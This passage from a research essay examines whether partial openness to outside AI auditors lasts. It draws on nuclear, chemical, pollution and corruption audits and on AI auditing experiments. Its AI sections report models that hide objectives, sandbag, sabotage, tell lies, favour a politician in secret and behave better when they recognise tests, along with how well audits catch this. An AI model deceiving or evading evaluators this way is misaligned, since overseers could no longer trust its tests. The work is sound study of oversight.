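Partial openness might widen because each concession becomes the standard for the next. A developer stands out if it is the only one hosting evaluators. Once most developers host them, a developer earns little praise for doing so but attracts attention if it stops. In the model, the benefit per period (b) falls and the penalty for withdrawing (P) rises. With δ still at 0.8, a pioneer with b = 2 and no penalty would tolerate a loss of up to 8 from a report. A later developer with b = 0.5 and P = 10 would tolerate a loss of up to 12.

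Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Charnock and colleagues record that in METR's first embedded assessment, in March, one person spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. By October Anthropic had admitted six evaluators. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. General support doesn't commit a company to anything, though, and a few months of announcements cannot show how any of these companies would respond to a damaging report.

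The argument that partial openness will collapse starts from the harm a finding does to the company that allowed it. If two developers have the same flaw and only one admits an evaluator, who publishes it, that developer is harmed and the other is not. Rational customers would suspect the secretive company at least as much, but a news story about the flaw names only the open one. Lawyers and legislators can also quote the report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that carry reputational or legal risk, and they suggest agreeing on procedures for publication and redaction in advance.

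Reductions in audit access could spread between developers in the same way as expansions. If one prominent developer withdraws and suffers little, the others learn that the penalty for withdrawing is lower than they thought. The first sign might be a shorter test or a narrower scope, since a developer can reduce access without announcing it.

Sociologists of organizations described a third possibility in 1977. Some organizations, such as schools, produce work that outsiders find hard to judge. They survive partly by adopting structures that everyone considers proper, such as certified teachers and approved courses. These structures often conflict with the daily work, so the organizations keep the two apart, which the sociologists called decoupling. Inspection becomes a ritual that outsiders go along with. For example, authorities check teachers' credentials more closely than what pupils learn.

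AI safety is also hard to judge from outside. A decoupled developer would host evaluators, publish their reports every quarter and appoint someone senior to reply, but the people who set release dates would ignore all of it. This kind of ceremonial openness should last the longest, because it keeps K close to zero, so even a small b sustains it. The people involved need not be cynical, since the same theory holds that people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things function.

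Charnock and colleagues recommend rules that would make decoupling easier to notice. The developer would make a named senior employee accountable for its response, publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. A developer could still comply only on paper, but outsiders would have a list of promised changes to check.

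Access can also widen and become ceremonial at the same time. More companies may admit evaluators while each keeps them away from anything important, and the rising number of participating companies would look like progress.

### Openness as a way to forestall law

Companies often restrain themselves when they fear that legislators will otherwise restrain them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political action is expensive for the people who want a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 6, so the campaign is worthwhile. If companies voluntarily provide half of what the law would have achieved, the law adds only 5, the campaign is no longer worthwhile, and the companies avoid having to provide the other half.

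*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* draws its evidence from toxic chemical releases. It uses membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and finds that a greater threat led firms to release less. It also sets out conditions under which such restraint leaves everyone better off, counting the money saved on political fights as a benefit. So a developer that opens up to avoid a law may still benefit the public.

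According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI made their September commitments in response to growing public and political pressure. Concessions made mainly because of pressure should weaken when the pressure does. But fear of regulation is unlikely to be the only motive. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* notes that voluntary environmental agreements are fairly common even without a strong regulatory threat.

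Voluntary schemes have failed badly when governments relied on them instead of rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, describes two cases. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns misjudged their exposure to falling house prices. Electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator relied on the plan instead of making rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

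### The nuclear industry's confidential inspections

The strongest precedent for lasting partial openness is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Around 2010, according to the commission, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each nuclear site for two weeks every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and a third were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection.

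INPO shared its inspectors' findings only with the inspected utility's executives and site managers. But once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one executive on why competitors accepted this: "The industry knows we sink or swim together".

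*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. As the title implies, an accident at any plant could have ruined all the utilities, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. In terms of the model, a bad grade did a utility little public harm, but quitting INPO would have harmed it greatly, and no utility ever quit. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for well-graded sites, and a utility that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.

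The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed INPO. It ran its own inspections, and INPO notified it of serious problems at particular plants. Their combined power became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep at work, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

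INPO did not have this authority at first. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011) recalls that some members challenged it during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more power. Wallace, a former utility executive, credits INPO and self-regulation with large improvements since the 1980s. A typical plant went from generating 63% of its maximum possible output to 91%, and from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none. Federal regulation and better engineering could account for some of this improvement, and their effects cannot be separated from INPO's using these figures. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have said that INPO inspected some plants without enough rigour, and have questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

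INPO still exists, and it helped prepare the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. But the commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced changes that reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's improved performance. If INPO still grades plants as strictly after these changes, that will be some evidence that peer pressure and insurance can sustain it even when the regulator is weaker.

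Frontier developers lack most of the conditions that sustained INPO. No insurer requires them to admit METR, and no regulator can shut down a model over METR's findings. They also compete over fast-changing technology, which makes them more like oil companies than nuclear utilities. The commission thought an INPO for offshore drilling would be harder to create, because drilling companies used varied technology and might not want inspectors from rival firms to see it. METR's staff do not work for a rival, which reduces the concern about secrecy but also removes the peer pressure. However, METR publishes its conclusions, while people living near a nuclear plant never learned the grade INPO gave it.

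### Partly open political regimes

Political scientists have long studied governments that permit some criticism but keep the power to stop it. Robert Dahl argued in *Polyarchy* (1971) that a government is more likely to tolerate opposition when toleration becomes less harmful to the government or suppression becomes more harmful to it. This is the political version of the repeated-access condition. Dahl also distinguished contestation, the freedom to oppose the government openly, from participation, meaning how many people may take part. When an evaluator can criticize a developer freely but the developer decides who else gets access, there is a good deal of contestation but very little participation.

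An authoritarian government may want some criticism. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, models a regime that lets journalists investigate low-level officials because exposing their failures improves government. The regime allows less of this when social tension is high, since reports of widespread discontent could help people organize an uprising. In an extension of the model, the regime may give the press less freedom when people can get information it cannot control, such as from the internet. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that over the years the authorities banned fewer reports and guided more.

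A developer following the same logic would welcome criticism of its monitoring software but keep evaluators away from its executives' decisions. It would also rather adjust a report's scope than ban the report. The early embedded assessments did concentrate on technical systems and the behaviour of AI agents. However, an innocent explanation is that these subjects are important and technical evaluators know how to investigate them.

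Full disclosure appears to be dangerous for autocracies. People join a protest when they expect others to join, and Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland argue in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015) that published economic data shape those expectations. When everyone can see that the economy is failing, people can guess that others are angry too. The paper's model predicts that protests in more transparent autocracies are more frequent and track the government's performance more closely, and the paper finds support for both predictions. Causation could also run the other way, because a regime close to revolt has little to lose and may publish more as a gamble. In Princeton University's *Q&A* on their later book, the three researchers report that transparency makes democracies more stable.

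People punish companies for bad performance differently from how they punish governments. A citizen who protests alone achieves little and may go to prison, so citizens need shared information to coordinate. A customer, engineer or investor can switch to another developer alone and at little risk. A damaging report can therefore hurt a developer without any coordination, which makes partial openness less likely to last. Competition can help preserve openness if customers or recruits prefer developers that admit evaluators, because a developer that withdrew access would then lose them to a rival.

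Unlike a regime that closes its newspapers, a company answers to a higher authority, since a legislature can order it to admit auditors. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. A developer covered by the law cannot respond to a bad audit by ending audits. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract still has the same reason to soften its report.

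## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Models of repeated access assume that an evaluator already has a damaging finding. Whether it will have one depends partly on what the developer lets it see. Researchers can test this by planting a known flaw in a model, giving auditors a fixed amount of access, and counting how often they find the flaw. The results bear on the detection term in the deterrence condition. They can show that auditors find more flaws with more access, but not that developers then behave differently, because no developer in these experiments received a finding and had to decide whether to delay a release.

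### Trading access against data and computing power

Developers and auditors argue mostly about access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out that an auditor also needs data and computing power, and that a developer might offer more of these instead of access. They varied access, data and computing power together on three audit tasks.

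In each task the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers and then judges new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's output. The next level adds the numerical scores behind that output. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. Data means the number of queries or transcripts the probe can use. Computing power is defined narrowly as the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, so it excludes the hardware an auditor would need to run a large model.

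When the answer is a number, Goyal and colleagues measure success by mean absolute error, the average size of the auditor's errors regardless of direction. If the true values for two models are 0.10 and 0.30, and the auditor estimates 0.14 and 0.28, the errors are 0.04 and 0.02 and the mean absolute error is 0.03.

The experiments use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) when the auditor has to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as lies and honest replies. The auditor gives every reply a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

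One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes. Access to a classifier's internals reduced the probe's error in estimating the gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes.

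This is because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor only needs to collect enough outputs. Suppose a classifier approves half of each group and an auditor compares the approval rates of 2 people from each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5, which is too large for the comparison to be useful. With 50 people from each group, it falls to √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1.

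That reasoning fails if the developer reports false outputs, which another task tested. A dishonest developer receives a query, runs the classifier on a different input, and reports the result as the answer. It chooses an input that reverses the decision but leaves the classifier about equally confident. A probe given only the decision stayed at an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its data or computing power. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, for a total of only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

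How much access a fairness auditor needs therefore depends on how far it trusts the developer. An auditor that knows the answers are genuine can work from outside. Otherwise, it needs access to the model's internals to learn whether its external audit was reliable, and even then it will often be wrong. A developer could also fabricate the internal values, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking a single answer.

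The task closest to frontier AI was lie detection in four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. A probe classified replies as lies or not, and access and data both made a large difference to how well it did so.

| Average AUROC | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
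| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues draw curves through combinations of resources that perform equally well. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can swap one resource for another, but where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource adds nothing. For lie detection, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer did slightly better than 3,000 without it. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to performance.

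Returns to access fell quickly after that. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer worried about secrecy could apparently share only the first of these layers without hurting the auditor's results much. But on Mistral, one of the four models, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could replace hidden layers. With only the text of the replies, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

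A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms. If the suspicion scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 93% of lies while flagging about 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag about 93 of them and nearly 700 honest replies.

Unfamiliar kinds of lie were a much bigger problem for the probes. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it fell to chance. More data usually made performance on these lies slightly worse, and more access did too for some kinds. This is probably because the probes had learned the signs of being told to lie rather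 than of lying in general.

The figures also overstate, in some ways, how well an auditor would do. The curves use the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and every probe was trained on correctly labelled examples. An auditor of a new frontier model would have few of these. But a different method might do better than these probes with the same resources.

### Auditing games

A probe tests for one thing that the researcher has specified, but a human auditor often has to work out what is wrong. Auditing games test how well auditors can do this. One team hides a problem in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

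Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. The team that failed had only black-box access. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data.

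This is weaker support for white-box access than it seems, because the losing team lacked both the model's internals and its training data. Since there was only one such team, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more, or whether the team was simply weaker. A later experiment suggests that both mattered. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human teams so that researchers could replay the game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search of its training data were both key to winning. The win rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents.

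Training data also mattered in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which studied models that secretly favour a particular politician. Black-box auditors detected nothing unless they already knew whom the model favoured, but checks of the training data did find evidence. Anyone who considers only black-box and white-box access can miss this, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data.

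The most discouraging game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team five models, two of which were sandbagging. With 160 person-hours and access to the models' internals, the team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and judged one of the two sandbaggers to be the only model fit to deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin.

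Lack of access does not explain the first result. Evidence from the models' internals would have somewhat improved the team's answers, but the team gave it little weight because it had raised false alarms and was hard to interpret. Deep access helps an auditor only if the auditor has methods it trusts. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had one team and only ten models, including a practice round. They also trained some models directly to underperform and gave some of the others suspicious habits, which makes the game more like catching a malicious developer than finding an accidental flaw.

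Anthropic's own auditors did much better against saboteurs that had not been trained to conceal their behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. Three of the five models would sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five models correctly in two hours. The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured the incriminating conversations, and a person had to read the worst ones. This is a reason to doubt that automation can make up for the few days that outside evaluators usually get.

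In all these games, the organizers gave auditors all the access they had promised. The model might deceive the auditor, but no company official narrowed the scope, supplied a different model or delayed the documents. Of the experiments here, only the false-answers task of Goyal and colleagues included a dishonest developer, and it used tiny models.

### Whether outputs are enough

Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The standard objection to it comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite that paper for the claim that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors.

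In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur instead treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They say it carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. Cen and Alur did not settle when an auditor needs more access, a question that Cen's later experiments with Goyal and Ho partly answer.

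Some audits succeed without access to a model's weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients, in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They mixed these with eight clean models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times by querying it. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Liu and Yang also supplied the weights for two of the clean models, but this hardly helped. Astra's description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without. Their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reported the same result on simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights, where the AI auditors benefited instead from being able to run calculations.

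Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of those were real but small, and 15% of the total could not be found in the model at all. Astra reported more problems per run in clean models (17.3) than in flawed ones (10.0). But it listed the planted flaw first in all but one of its successful runs. The task was also easier than auditing a frontier model. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24.

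Sheshadri and colleagues compared black-box and white-box tools on language models with less obvious problems. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was correct. With ordinary conversation it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used another AI model to produce varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

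No white-box tool did as well. On one of the easier groups of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them confess to faults they did not have and cut overall success to 22.3%. For the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

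This means that an evaluator offered a choice between white-box access and a larger query budget should not automatically choose white-box access. Internals may still be useful to auditors, though. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often turned up relevant evidence that their investigator agent then ignored or misread. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far behind today's best, and a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

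Better tools could determine whether an audit deters a developer. Suppose again that a developer gains 20 by skipping a safety test, with coverage at 0.5, publication at 0.9 and the loss at 100. If the skipped test were as hard to discover as these hidden behaviours, auditing through ordinary conversation would give the developer an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.355 × 0.9 × 100 = 16, which is less than the gain and so too little to deter. The best black-box tool would raise the expected loss to 26, which is more than the gain.

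### Models that recognise tests

The stronger argument for deep access in 2026 is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested and behave better. When a model does this, more queries of the same kind produce more misleading evidence. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe.

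Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. On these figures, an ordinary test would have detected the problem but understated it by almost half.

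Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of the signs that it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but its internal activations showed unspoken signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. A different method of interpreting activations found such signs 16% of the time, though the two methods may not have covered the same tests.

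Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a developer has a tool for suppressing evaluation awareness, Apollo wants evaluators to get an equivalent. It also wants them to have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Developers object that this access would put their secrets at risk. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since the access would make its own work easier and more valuable, but its argument does not depend on trusting Apollo because Anthropic's own tests also support it.

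The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues measured partly answer Apollo's request for activations. If one hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit, a developer could meet much of that request without exposing the whole model. But Goyal and colleagues used their probes to detect lies that models told on instruction, and nobody checked whether the models recognised the tests. A model concealing its behaviour from evaluators is closer to the case of unfamiliar lies, on which probes with full access scored only 0.67. That result weakens both the case for giving auditors only one layer and Apollo's hope that activations will expose deception.

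Apollo's best evidence comes from changing a model's reasoning and watching what it does next. Goyal and colleagues tested only how much an auditor gains from reading more layers, so their curves do not show how quickly the returns to intervention diminish. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes a more modest use of internals, in which auditors would check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. An auditor could use a positive result to judge how much to rely on the model's good behaviour in tests, though it would not prove that the model behaves differently when unobserved.

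Apollo's request for the same access as the developer's own testers may be its easiest to defend, because nobody has to decide how many layers are enough. Anthropic had already built the tools that produced the 6.5% figure. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have found that figure, and cannot check it now that Anthropic has published it.

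## Studies of auditors' independence in other industries

The auditors in these games had no reason to hide a flaw once they found it, but an auditor that depends on its client may have a reason to hide flaws, however much access it gets. The best evidence on this comes from other industries, where researchers have compared auditors' reports with independent measurements.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

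In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an inaccurate report could end an auditor's certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

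Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a treatment that ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
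- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

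The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of plants in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% exceeded it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the treatment cut these false reports by about 80%.

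The same results give a rough estimate of how often an auditor reported a violation when there was one, assuming auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that the auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

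The improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (15 in the second year), and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a treated plant than at an untreated one.

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and auditors known for leniency still win business if plants choose their own auditors, even with occasional checks.

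The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to untreated plants, although something else could have changed at the same time. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Auditors who had recently been back-checked also seemed to report more accurately at untreated plants, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

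Factory inspections give some idea of how payment by the factory affects the results when the factory does not control the rest of the arrangement. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed brands' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour and fire exits. The brand nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay. The study compared inspections of the same factory, adjusted for other differences between them, and found that inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 instead of the average 6.5.

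This effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, as one would expect if fear of losing the client matters more than who pays the fee. But the comparison is loose, because payment was not randomly assigned, and without back-checks Short and colleagues could not tell how many violations inspectors missed under either arrangement. Inspectors may have missed many. In 2012, social auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard, and within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits.

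Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, which fits the theory that agencies inflate ratings to keep clients.

Familiarity and skill also affected the factory inspections. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 0.3 fewer per inspection, when a member had inspected the factory before. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning inspector. Postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. More surprisingly, unannounced visits didn't either, although the estimate was for slightly more violations.

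### When honest reports change conduct

About six months after the last audits in Gujarat, engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the treated plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty untreated plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

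The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. To illustrate, if these rates were exactly 10% and 70% and also applied to audit reports, and if auditors were equally honest about violations of every size, the treatment would raise a mild violator's risk of a severe penalty from 3.5% to about 9%, and the worst violator's from about 25% to 60%. Only the worst violator would then have much reason to buy new equipment.

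*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) examined the effect of making audits certain in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that had received public money to surface a road. Before construction began, a random selection of villages learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The rest faced the usual chance of about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples out of each road and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost. The study measured missing spending as the gap between this estimate and the village's accounts.

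Missing spending on roads averaged 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those that expected an audit. In one version of the analysis, the difference shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8 and could be due to chance. When culverts and retaining walls are included, missing spending fell by about 9 points in every version. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

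Still, missing spending fell by less than a third even though audit coverage rose 25-fold. The other factors in the deterrence condition were weak. The auditors found a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually a breach of procedure, such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which could not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors did read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which mattered most where voters could soon act on them. Olken estimates that in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, missing spending would fall to about 6%.

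Officials also shifted to giving more of the paid work to their relatives, a form of favouritism the auditors did not check. They may have had innocent reasons, such as trusting relatives to work harder. But this is the kind of displacement Burnat and Davidson's model predicts for AI developers, who would concentrate on reducing the harms that auditors can observe well.

Increasing public involvement was less effective than auditing. Olken also randomly chose villages from both the audited and unaudited groups and had hundreds of invitations to project meetings distributed in each village. This raised attendance by about 40%. Missing wages fell, because workers had a personal reason to check them, but missing materials did not. Since materials made up about three-quarters of spending, the total amount missing barely changed.

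The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without outside checks or penalties. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after several accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

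In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the reports facilities file with the federal environmental regulator, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme polluted more than similar companies when it began, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

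Companies chose whether to join, so these figures do not prove that membership slowed their progress. On a second measure, which compares facilities' emissions with those of similar facilities, the members' lag is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress is much stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

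King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, could protect careless companies' reputations by making them look the same to outsiders as careful ones. They contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's INPO, which had a federal regulator behind it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of Responsible Care as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says the research directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He adds that effective schemes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

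### What carries over to AI

The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading because the concentration of particles in a chimney has a true value and the law set a fixed limit for it. AI evaluators often have neither a true value to measure nor a fixed limit to compare it with. If two of them disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, one may just be better at prompting it. Back-checks should work for results that another team can reproduce, such as a score on a fixed set of tasks. They would help much less with a judgement that catastrophic risk is low, where a lenient evaluator has more discretion, so accuracy would probably improve less than it did in Gujarat.

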